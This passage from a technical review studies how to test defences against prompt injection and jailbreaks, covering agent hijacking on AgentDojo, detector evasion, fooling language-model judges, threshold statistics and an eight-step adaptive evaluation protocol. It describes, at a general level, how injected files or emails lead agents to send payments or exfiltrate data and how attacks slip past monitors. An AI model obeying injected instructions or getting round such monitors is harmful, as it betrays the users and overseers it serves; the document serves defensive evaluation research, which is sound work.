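| PromptGuard 2 | Filter | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10% | 2% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Rules for tool calls | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Plan that can change | 30% | 1% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because it had to write its program before the agent had seen any of the pages, so its results were the same as those of an agent that was switched off. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, one of the ways CaMeL handles actions that depend on untrusted data. PIGuard lost most of its usefulness too, because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, so restricting actions is not the only approach that reduces usefulness on such tasks.

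Garby and colleagues recovered some of the lost usefulness by letting the plan state in advance which untrusted data the agent may act on. Their agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding the agent to trust the file stopped the attack but also made the legitimate task impossible.

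### What detectors still have to do

A label shows where an instruction came from, but in a case like the replaced file, that doesn't settle whether the agent should follow it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests, because an attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. For example, if an agent accepts new bank details emailed in a supplier's name, it will sometimes pay a thief, but if it rejects them, it will sometimes leave a real supplier unpaid. The argument assumes that the agent can't check the claim. A company can avoid the dilemma by phoning the supplier on a number it already has.

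Asking the user to approve each action helps only if the user approves something specific. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but the monitor records only that the agent may send one message. An injected instruction can then make the agent use that approval to send her private data. If the approval covers the exact text, the attacker can't send anything else. But people who have to approve many exact texts may stop reading them.

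Limits on actions also don't prevent harmful text. A poisoned document can lead an agent to write a misleading summary without calling any tool. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the answer itself is harmful, so there is no untrusted source to isolate and no tool to withdraw. Slow escalation in a chatbot is usually a jailbreak of this kind, so the defence has to come from detectors and the model's own training.

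A system can combine a proved limit with a defence that its designers can only test. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes such a system and reports the two parts separately. When attackers adapted to the system, none of them got past the proved limit on the model's authority, but the tested defence stopped 87 per cent of injections, down from 94 per cent.

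## How can we tell whether an adaptive test was strong enough and realistic?

A low attack success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares testing a defence to proving a theorem. A reader can reject a proof by finding a faulty step, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reader can reject a test by finding a fault in the attack, without breaking the defence.

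### Checks on the results

Some faults in an adaptive test are visible in its results. An attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can, so the success rate of the best attack never falls as the budget grows. If the measured rate falls, something is wrong with the attack.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against its budget, which for images is usually how much the attacker may change each pixel. The plot should extend until the attack always succeeds. This must eventually happen, because an attacker who may change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey, which leaves any classifier guessing. If the success rate levels off at 70 per cent even with an unlimited budget, the attack is broken.

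Extra knowledge should never make an attacker less successful either. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* uses the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defence does better against the more powerful attacker. For example, an attacker with full access to the model might succeed less often than one who can only send queries. MTK's results look like another example, because a stock attack got past the detector far more often than a tailored one.

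Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of attack steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original run was too short. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Signs of a failed search

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six warning signs that a gradient-based attack is failing, which can be found by examining the attack as it runs. The paper tests them on images, audio and malware but not on language models, so the last column below gives only rough equivalents for language models.

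| Warning sign | What has gone wrong | Rough equivalent for text |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The attack has no direction to follow | Nearly every message gets the same score |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny changes make the error jump, so the gradient misleads | The same message gets different results each time |
| Silent success | The attack finds a working example, then discards it | The search returns its last message instead of its best |
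| Incomplete optimisation | The attack was still improving when it stopped | Success was still rising at the last query |
| Transfer failure | The attack beats a stand-in but not the real defence | An injection works only on the undefended agent |
| Unlimited attack fails | The search is stuck | The search fails even with the detector switched off |

Silent success is a programming error, and Pintor and colleagues found it in a standard attack as implemented in the four most widely used attack libraries. Incomplete optimisation can be just as damaging. The designers of one defence attacked it with 10 steps and reported 48 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps.

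When Pintor and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on adversarial examples, it remained 48 per cent accurate and none of the signs appeared. An attack can therefore fail without producing them. But their absence shows only that the attack avoided six known faults. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find bugs but can't show that there are none.

### Planting a weakness

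Zimmermann and colleagues propose a more direct check, which is to give the attack something to find. For each test image, they build a modified classifier in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, some well inside the allowed limit and some exactly on it.
2. Keep all the original classifier's layers except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the slightly altered copies in one class, and the copies on the limit in another.
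4. Run the designers' attack on the result.

Every copy on the limit is now a successful adversarial example, so a sound attack should find one. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95 per cent of images to pass. They also try random changes, using about as many attempts as the attack. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to be very informative.

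A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector does not flag the planted examples. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector was built for a different task and may rarely flag anything in this one. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the detector does flag, and the attack has to find one of them. An attack that passes both versions is evidently taking the detector into account.

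The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. One of the two was a detector with a reported accuracy of 99 per cent under attack. Its designers had used an attack that ignored the detector. That attack scored 26 per cent on the regular test and 63 per cent on the inverted one. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99 per cent and cut accuracy to below 12 per cent.

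The test also passed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack worked properly but the designers had given it the wrong target. It tried to change whatever label the classifier gave, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find. Four improved attacks failed the test but still seriously damaged the defences, so even a successful attack may be much weaker than the best one.

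### Using the checks on text

A text attacker can usually type anything, so a tester can't check the attack by lifting a limit on how much it changes the input. The tester can instead check separately whether the attack can cause harm and whether it can score below the detector's threshold. It should nearly always cause harm when the detector is off, and it should always score below the threshold when it no longer has to cause harm, since harmless text such as a cake recipe does. An attack that fails either check is unlikely to cause harm and evade the detector at once. The search that Nasr and colleagues used sometimes failed even against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, so those failures are not evidence that a filter on that model works.

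Levelling off is weaker evidence for text than for images. The same search levelled off while people were still succeeding on cases where it had failed, so the defences still had weaknesses that the search had not found.

Planting a weakness should also work, though the tester has to design it. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and an attack known to do harm scores 0.82. Raising the threshold to 0.83 guarantees that at least one working attack gets through, and the search should find it or something similar. The weakness has to be one that a search could find. A filter that lets through any message containing a particular string of twelve random characters is badly flawed, but failing to guess the string isn't evidence that the attack is weak.

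### What DRIFT's adaptive tests establish

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-part defence of the same name against prompt injection. A planner reads only the user's request and lists the tool calls it expects, with their details. A validator compares each actual call with the list. It allows unexpected calls that only read data, and asks a language model whether other unexpected calls fit the request. An isolator looks for and removes instructions in the tools' replies that conflict with the request.

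On AgentDojo, a fixed attack succeeded 30.67 per cent of the time against an undefended agent and 1.35 per cent of the time against one using DRIFT. Li, Liu and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. Handwritten injections meant to persuade DRIFT's isolator that there was nothing to remove succeeded 2.05 per cent of the time. Injections optimised with PAIR, an automated method in which a language model keeps revising its attack, succeeded 1.97 per cent of the time.

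The increases of 0.70 and 0.62 percentage points are less reassuring than they look, because the tests left little room for larger ones. Both attacks targeted only the isolator. In a separate experiment without the isolator, the fixed attack succeeded 5.41 per cent of the time. So an adaptive attack that disabled the isolator completely, but otherwise worked like the fixed attack, would have gained only about four percentage points.

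Li, Liu and colleagues regarded the isolator as the only part an attacker could target with handwritten injections. The validator also seems vulnerable, because it judges actions proposed by an agent that may have read injected text. An attacker might do better by choosing a harmful action that resembles what the user asked for.

Several other details make the result hard to interpret:

- The overall rates are simple averages over four scenarios. In the banking scenario, the handwritten attack raised the success rate from 4.86 to 7.64 per cent, and in the other three it changed nothing.
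- Li, Liu and colleagues optimised the PAIR injections on "several cases" and then reported results for the whole benchmark. Most cases probably faced an injection fitted to a different one.
- They did not report the number of queries, or how success changed with it.
- They did not report how well the adapted injections worked on an undefended agent. The agent completed more of its users' tasks under the handwritten attack than under the fixed one (55 against 51 per cent), which may mean that the new wording was less disruptive and the attack weaker.

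The tests show that one obvious trick against one part of DRIFT mostly fails, and that an adaptive attacker can succeed at least 2 per cent of the time. They don't rule out a higher success rate for a better attacker. Tramèr and colleagues broke image defences whose designers had also run adaptive tests.

DRIFT's planner is a better reason for confidence than its adaptive tests, because it finishes its list before the agent reads anything untrusted. With the planner alone, the fixed attack succeeded 2.14 per cent of the time, but the agent completed only 43 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 64 per cent when undefended. The validator recovered most of that loss, but the adaptive tests did not target it.

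### A common yardstick

If two teams each attack their own defence, and the first team succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, the second defence may be stronger or the second team may be worse at attacking. Attacks tailored to each defence give the best estimate of its security, but they are a poor basis for ranking defences.

A standard set of attacks removes the differences in skill. The best-known set for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers, uses it. But AutoAttack doesn't change its strategy to suit an unusual defence, and designers know in advance what it will do. A designer who keeps adjusting a defence until AutoAttack fails has tuned the defence to the test.

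Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of AutoPGD, which is part of AutoAttack, on seven defences. They also fixed the faults that the warning signs had revealed in the designers' own attacks. The table gives each defence's accuracy on 100 images under the more damaging version of AutoPGD.

| Defence | Designers' attack | AutoPGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
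| Detector using several layers | 75% | 2% | 3% |
| Detector using responses to small changes | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Noisy activation function | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |

AutoPGD was about as good as the repaired attacks on four of the defences and much worse on the other three. Against AutoPGD, JPEG compression is easily the strongest of the seven defences, but it is among the weakest against the repaired attacks. AutoAttack's other two attacks, one of which needs no gradients, might have narrowed these gaps.

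RobustBench avoids some of these errors by excluding randomised classifiers and those without usable gradients. This makes its ranking more trustworthy, but readers can't use it to tell whether an excluded defence works.

A tester can also standardise the search method instead of the attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes a comparison in which six automated methods each revised their injections in response to the text defence they faced. Each defence therefore faces attacks tailored to it, developed with similar effort. This is fairer than comparing different teams' attacks, but a search method may still suit one defence better than another, and designers can eventually tune their defences against the method too.

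Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the results of different attacks case by case. If one attack succeeds on half the cases and a second succeeds on the other half, each has a 50 per cent success rate, but an attacker who can try both succeeds every time.

### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models may make even less progress than the earlier work on images, because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

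An attack on a chatbot succeeds if the answer is harmful, which is harder to define than a wrong label from an image classifier because people disagree about what counts as harm. Without a formula for harm, an automated search has no exact quantity to maximise. Automated attacks on image classifiers reliably found worse cases than people could, but people have often outdone automated attacks on language models. Designers therefore can't find out how a defence does against a strong attacker just by running a program.

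Testers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence can also look good merely because it resembles the judge. In the extreme case, a defence uses the judge itself as a filter and blocks every answer the judge would mark as harmful, so its measured attack success rate is zero however many harmful answers the judge misses.

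Attackers can also manipulate judges. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 ways of getting a judge to overrate a poor answer, and many worked across several tasks and models. A commercial judge run by Alibaba resisted the standard attacks but gave inflated scores when the researchers combined optimised text with long endings. These judges rated quality rather than harm, but an optimised jailbreak might fool a judge of harm in the same way, and the tester would then miscount it.

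Measuring whether an attack succeeded is less of a problem for prompt injection. AgentDojo has a separate check for whether the agent completed each injected task, such as sending a payment, so no one has to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues' argument about measuring success therefore applies more to jailbreaks than to prompt injection.

They also point out that companies update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a result. They acknowledge some contrary views, including the view that the work has become harder because it now deals with real security problems instead of toy ones.

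### Would a real attacker do this?

A strong attack may be one that nobody would use outside a laboratory. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

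This is useful evidence about ordinary attackers, but it would miss the best ones, because a page that completely fooled the detector would not have been among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the claim in their title.

They also object to testing a model by itself. Facebook's spam defence has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past them all. It also delays its response, so an attacker gets little feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't query, and concludes that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits in that setting.

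An attacker may also have an easier way to cause the same harm. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* discusses the much-studied threat of subtly altering a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Similarly, someone blocked by a chatbot's filter may turn to a model without one.

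Carlini and colleagues reply that a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less. This is true if the fully informed attacker uses the best possible attack, but a tester has only the attack they managed to build. If that attack was weak, an outsider with a better idea may still beat the defence, so the argument works only if the attack passes the checks on its strength.

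Testing with a strong, fully informed attack is more useful when the attack fails than when it succeeds. If it succeeds 2 per cent of the time, most outsiders will probably do no better. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, an outsider's success rate could be almost anything up to that, and only a test with a realistic attacker can narrow it down.

Another reply is that once a skilled person finds an attack, others can copy it or run the same software. Gradients may not be essential either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests, as an assumption, that an attacker without them could follow the same procedure but pick candidate changes at random. For language models, the lack of gradients is hardly an obstacle. The search and the human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests did not use gradients, and anyone can download several of the filters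 they attacked.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the resources an attack takes. Researchers usually measure these by counting queries, which can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their own expertise. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Of the 88 papers on attacking machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

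### Is a fitted attack circular?

A critic might say that we learn nothing new about a detector from an attack optimised against it, because a search designed to lower a score will lower it. On this view, an attack is informative only if it comes from someone who never saw the detector. The opposite view is that real attackers fit their attacks to whatever detector they face, so the test is meant to do the same.

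An adaptive attack is not guaranteed to succeed, because it has to lower the score and still do harm. Biswas's rewritten injections often failed to do harm. Pintor and colleagues' attacks left one classifier 48 per cent accurate and others close to zero, so an attack fitted to the defence can separate stronger defences from weaker ones.

The two views make more sense as answers to different questions. One is whether a mechanism works, meaning whether the score responds to something that attacks have in common, and the other is whether a system is secure against people trying to beat it. Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, 85 per cent of attacks by people who had never seen it, and 5 per cent of attacks fitted to it. The 85 per cent is good evidence that the mechanism works, even though the 5 per cent shows that the detector can't by itself stop a determined attacker.

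Fitting attacks to the detector that scores them spoils a test of the mechanism. Corll wanted to test whether CUSUM could add up weak evidence, and used one detector to shape the attacks and another to score them. If Corll had instead selected attacks that scored just above the CUSUM allowance on the second detector, CUSUM would have looked good because of the selection. That would have been circular, and also wrong in a security test, because no attacker chooses attacks to suit the defender.

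*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* traces part of the dispute to who moves first. An attack method that ignores the detector always produces the same kind of input, so a defender who collects samples can learn to recognise it. The defender's task is much harder if the attacker moves second and can adapt to the detector. Several early papers on detecting adversarial images did not make clear which case they addressed. Carlini and Wagner broke those detectors by moving second, but this did not show whether the detectors were useful against attacks already in circulation.

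Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to understand how attacks and defences work. Companies often use malware detectors that they expect a motivated attacker to beat, because the detectors still catch known families of malware and help analysts decide which files to examine first. Detectors used this way should be judged by their detection rate on malware that wasn't adapted to evade them. That rate stops being the relevant one once malware writers start checking their files against the detector before releasing them.

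## What should an adaptive evaluation protocol contain?

An evaluation protocol sets in advance how a test will run and what counts as a success, so that nobody can adjust either after seeing the results. The eight steps below suit any defence that compares a score with a threshold.

Much of the evidence for them comes from a benchmark that Jain and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model does a task such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and another tries to make it break a specific rule. Each contest, called a battle, lasts up to 15 rounds, and only the attacker keeps a memory of earlier rounds. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each as both attacker and defender. Each of the nine pairings ran five battles per scenario, for a total of 945.

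### Step 1: State the threat model and the harm condition

The threat model should include whether the attacker can start again after failing, as well as the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, an attacker won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that forgot each failed attempt, but only 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered. A chatbot usually doesn't remember failed attempts once the user opens a new chat, so a test that never lets the attacker start again would make most chatbots look safer than they are.

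The same attacker won only 8 of 54 battles when given instructions written specifically for defenders with memory. This tailored attack was probably weak, like the one on the detector MTK.

The protocol should define the harm condition just as carefully. In one scenario, the attacker wins if the defender approves vulnerable code, but some attackers were credited with wins for submitting code they had already repaired. In other scenarios, the scoring rule did not count protected text that appeared inside a refusal. Under a broader rule, the number of successes in the 945 battles rose from 108 (11 per cent) to 152 (16 per cent), though some of the additional successes only repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

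Testers who decide what counts as a success after seeing the results can pick a rule that gives the result they want. They may also lose data. Thirteen battles stopped early because of events that the final rule did not count as successes, so nobody knows how those battles would have ended.

### Step 2: Set the threshold on separate harmless data

The tester collects harmless sessions that resemble the real traffic and splits them at random into two sets. The tester uses one set to choose the threshold and the other to measure the false-positive rate. Using the same set for both would only reproduce the rate the tester had aimed for.

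The tester should count flagged sessions as well as flagged messages, because one false alarm can end a session. If a detector flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, the share of 20-message sessions with at least one false alarm can range from 1 to 20 per cent. The share is 1 per cent if the detector flags every message in a few sessions and none in the others, and 20 per cent if no session has more than one false alarm. If false alarms are independent, it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent.

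Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. With 2,000 harmless sessions and a target of 1 per cent, only 20 sessions determine the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent.

### Step 3: Freeze the defence

Once the threshold is set, nobody should change it, the detector or the protected model until the attacks are over. Corll did this in the CUSUM experiments, fixing the single-event threshold before generating any attacks. Corll kept that threshold even though the detector separated attacks from harmless events poorly at it. If a detector updates itself, the tester should fix the update rule and let the detector keep updating.

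A company may also change a model that testers reach over the internet, so testers should record the version of each model where the provider makes this possible. In a scenario where the attacker poses as the person running a game, Claude Opus 4.6 won none of its five battles against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it won 10 of 15 in a follow-up experiment. If nothing had changed, a split this uneven would have had a probability of about 1.6 per cent. It could still be luck, since the benchmark has many such pairings, but a model or the set-up may have changed between the runs. Jain and colleagues could not verify which version of each model had answered.

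### Step 4: Test at several levels of knowledge

Three levels of attacker knowledge cover most cases: an outsider who sees only the system's replies, someone who also knows how the defence works, and someone with a complete copy of the defence, including its threshold. Comparing their success rates shows how much the defence depends on secrecy. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* follows Kerckhoffs's principle and keeps only credentials secret from the attacker.

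Access to the real target also matters. Jain and colleagues replayed the attackers' messages from 62 successful battles without changing them. The messages worked in 67 per cent of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12 per cent against the other two models. An attacker who can practise only on a different model is therefore at a serious disadvantage, and so is a tester who reuses attacks from another study.

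The disadvantage depends on which model the attacker practised on. Messages that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while messages that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, described a similar pattern among 13 models in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A tester who has to practise on a stand-in model should therefore pick a robust one.

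### Step 5: Give attackers the last move and a stated budget

Freezing the defence before the attacks begin gives the attackers the last move. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much difference this can make. CAISI tested agents running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known injections much better than the previous version. CAISI staff and testers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed attacks specifically for the new version.

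The testers developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks from one of AgentDojo's four environments, then measured them on the remaining tasks from that environment. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the strongest new one 81 per cent. Because the two groups of tasks were separate, the testers could not have fitted the attacks to the tasks used for measurement. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment they are targeting.

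A success rate means little without the budget behind it. Jain and colleagues scored their 945 battles as if each had stopped after a given number of rounds:

| Rounds allowed | Attacks succeeding on Opus 4.6 | On GPT-5.4 | On Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gave a range of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent after 15 rounds, which Jain and colleagues later revised to the figures shown. Success was still rising when the battles stopped at 15 rounds, a limit set to save computing power, so these figures are not an upper bound.

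Evaluators should also state in the budget what attackers learn from each attempt. On three scenarios, attackers allowed 15 attempts won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, but none when they could not. Repeating the same attack can also help, because a language model may respond differently to the same input each time. When CAISI's testers tried the same attacks 25 times instead of once, average success over five injected tasks rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

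### Step 6: Use several kinds of attacker, including people

Any one attacker misses some successful inputs. Jain and colleagues report that their three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone (the conference abstract said up to 2.4 times). This is weaker evidence for using varied attackers than it appears, because no two successful inputs against a given model were identical. The combined figure is therefore just the sum of the three attackers' successes, and it took three times as many battles as one attacker alone.

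Counting the scenarios in which an attacker won at least once gives a better idea of how much it helps to use several different attackers. Against Gemini, the best single attacker won in 9 scenarios and the three together won in 12. Against GPT-5.4 the numbers were 8 and 9, and against Opus both were 7. Adding attackers sometimes revealed new weaknesses, but far fewer than you would expect from the headline ratio.

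Language models used as attackers also refuse to try some strategies, so Jain and colleagues see their benchmark as a complement to human testers. In the competition that CAISI helped analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They succeeded against all 13 models at least once, which is unsurprising given an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. More usefully, the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently more robust.

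### Step 7: Let the defender repair, then attack again

A defender who has seen the successful attacks can usually block them, so replaying them after a repair tests very little. The tester should set the threshold again on harmless data and give the attackers a new budget for attacking the repaired defence.

Jain and colleagues tried a simple repair: they added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust late additions that contradict the original material. Over six scenarios, one attacker's success rate fell from 41 to 26 per cent. In two scenarios where the attacker falsely claims authority, its wins fell from 23 of 90 battles to none. In a third, where it tries to extract another user's password, it won 18 of 45 both before and after. The attacker could react to the defender's replies but had not seen the new paragraph, so the next test should use an attacker that has read it.

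Test results also go out of date when the defence stays the same. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its detection rate fell from 99.8 to 94.5 per cent, so the share of attacks it missed grew more than 25-fold.

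Piet and colleagues assumed that the attackers did not know about the detector. The jailbreaks changed because chatbot companies kept fixing the old ones. The fall therefore shows how a detector degrades over time when nobody is trying to evade it, and an adaptive attacker could cause a much larger one.

Piet and colleagues found that weekly retraining kept average detection at 99.7 per cent with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, even when the detector labelled its own training data. But they warn that this works only while jailbreaks change gradually, and they did not test an attacker who tries to poison the training data. A report on a detector should therefore give the date of the test and when the next one is due.

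### Step 8: Report the whole curve

The main result should be a set of curves showing attack success against budget, with one curve for each of several operating points. The detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged caught 98.0 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and 95.8 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The stricter limit on false positives therefore roughly doubled the share of attacks that got through, from 2.0 to 4.2 per cent. Where harm can be measured in amounts, such as money or records, the tester can plot damage instead of attack success.

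Averages can hide the results that matter most. CAISI's 57 per cent is an average over five injected tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Stealing data succeeded much less often than the average but would do far more harm. Jain and colleagues found that models could have opposite weaknesses. In 60 battles per scenario, one attacker obtained the protected password from Opus 38 times and from Gemini 12 times. When it tried to get a rejected research paper accepted by inventing review scores, it never fooled Opus but fooled Gemini 47 times. The overall rates, in which Opus did better, would mislead a company with passwords to protect.

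The report should also include how much the defence interferes with users' tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* measures attack success and the share of users' tasks completed, both under attack and without one. If only attack success were measured, an agent that abandoned its work whenever it read an email would appear very secure.

Publishing the individual scores lets other people check the arithmetic. Two programs written from a mathematical description alone reproduced Corll's main figures to six decimal places, though this could not test whether the detector's scores were correct.

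### What counts as an independent case?

Suppose a tester runs four models on three tasks. Corll warns that these 12 runs are not 12 independent cases. If one task is easy to attack, all four models will probably fail on it, so after seeing two of them fail, the tester learns little from the other two.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If each task has m runs and the correlation between runs on the same task is ρ, then n runs are worth about

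n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 12 runs, four per task and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 12/3.4, or about 3.5. If the runs on each task always agree, it gives exactly 3. Only if they are unrelated does it give 12.

What counts as a case depends on the claim. Twelve runs on three tasks are good evidence about how often attacks succeed on those tasks. For a claim about tasks in general, the sample size is three, however many times the tester runs each task. In an adaptive test, each attack goal is usually one case. A search that tries 500 messages to reach one goal counts as one case, and the 500 messages are part of the attack budget.

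Collections of attacks often contain fewer distinct attacks than their size suggests. Piet and colleagues made 3,000 of their jailbreaks by inserting different harmful requests into only 76 templates from a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. A detector that recognises the most popular templates will do well on the full set of 3,000.

Corll asks researchers to state what they treat as an independent case and to calculate the uncertainty on that basis. The bootstrap, a common method, draws many new samples from the results and measures how much the estimate varies between them. For a claim about tasks, the bootstrap should draw whole tasks, with all their runs, instead of single runs. Jain and colleagues did something similar with their replayed messages, keeping all the trials of each original battle together.

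### What zero successes show

If no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be well above zero. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p. All n independent trials then fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

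p ≈ 3/n.

Zero successes in 60 trials are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5 per cent, and lowering this bound to 1 per cent takes 300 trials with no successes. Jain and colleagues give 6 per cent for zero in 60 because they calculate a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.

For small n, the approximation overestimates the bound, and the first equation gives the exact value. Zero successes in 12 independent trials give a bound of 22 per cent. If the 12 trials come from running four models on the same three tasks, and the models always agree on each task, n is 3 and the bound is 63 per cent.

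The bound also applies only to the attacker who made the attempts. Jain and colleagues' attackers without memory succeeded in none of 36 battles, which gives an upper bound of about 8 per cent on their success rate, even on the generous assumption that the battles were independent. The same models succeeded in 36 per cent of battles once they could see their earlier attempts.

### Official guidance

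Government guidance covers much of this protocol in outline. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers of leading models. Developers should state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are considering, list the safeguards, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI also wants outsiders to gather or assess some of the evidence.

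AISI's outline is broader than a test of one detector, because it covers measures such as keeping dangerous users off the system. It is also less specific, and accepts tests on existing data sets as one kind of evidence, alongside human and automated attacks. Defences have often done well on fixed data sets and then failed adaptive tests, so such results should count for little on their own.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, describes how a developer could estimate the effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, then use that estimate to model how many people would give up or be slowed down. The developer would keep measuring after release, for example by paying people who report jailbreaks, and respond if the estimated risk became too high.

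AISI suggests testing safeguards separately when testing them together is impractical, then combining the results. This is reasonable, but multiplying the separate evasion rates assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

CAISI recommends improving shared benchmarks, developing attacks for the system under test, reporting results for each task and allowing repeated attack attempts.

In 2025, AISI said that it expected to update its principles, but the list of its testing team's posts up to 23 November 2026 includes no announcement of a new edition. The latest post on that list is a case study of how the choice of attack policy can make tests of monitors misleading. International guidance has a larger gap, because the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, covers automated evaluations but excludes safeguard testing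 and adversarial probing.

### A worked example

Suppose a company builds a drift monitor to protect its chatbot against slow escalation. After each turn, the monitor measures how close the conversation is to known harmful topics and adds the result to a CUSUM total. If the total reaches the threshold, the session ends. The example and all its numbers are invented.

In the threat model, the attacker is a user who wants a specific harmful answer, can open new accounts and may spend up to 100 sessions on each goal. The tester writes 80 goals on different topics, gives the attackers 20 to practise on and keeps 60 for scoring. An attack succeeds if the chatbot gives an answer before the session ends and two trained graders both judge that it would really help with the goal. The graders do not know whether the monitor was on.

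The company supplies 4,000 harmless sessions averaging eight messages each. The tester uses half of the sessions to set three thresholds, aiming to flag 0.5, 2 and 5 per cent of sessions, and the other half to measure the actual rates. The company then freezes the monitor and the chatbot.

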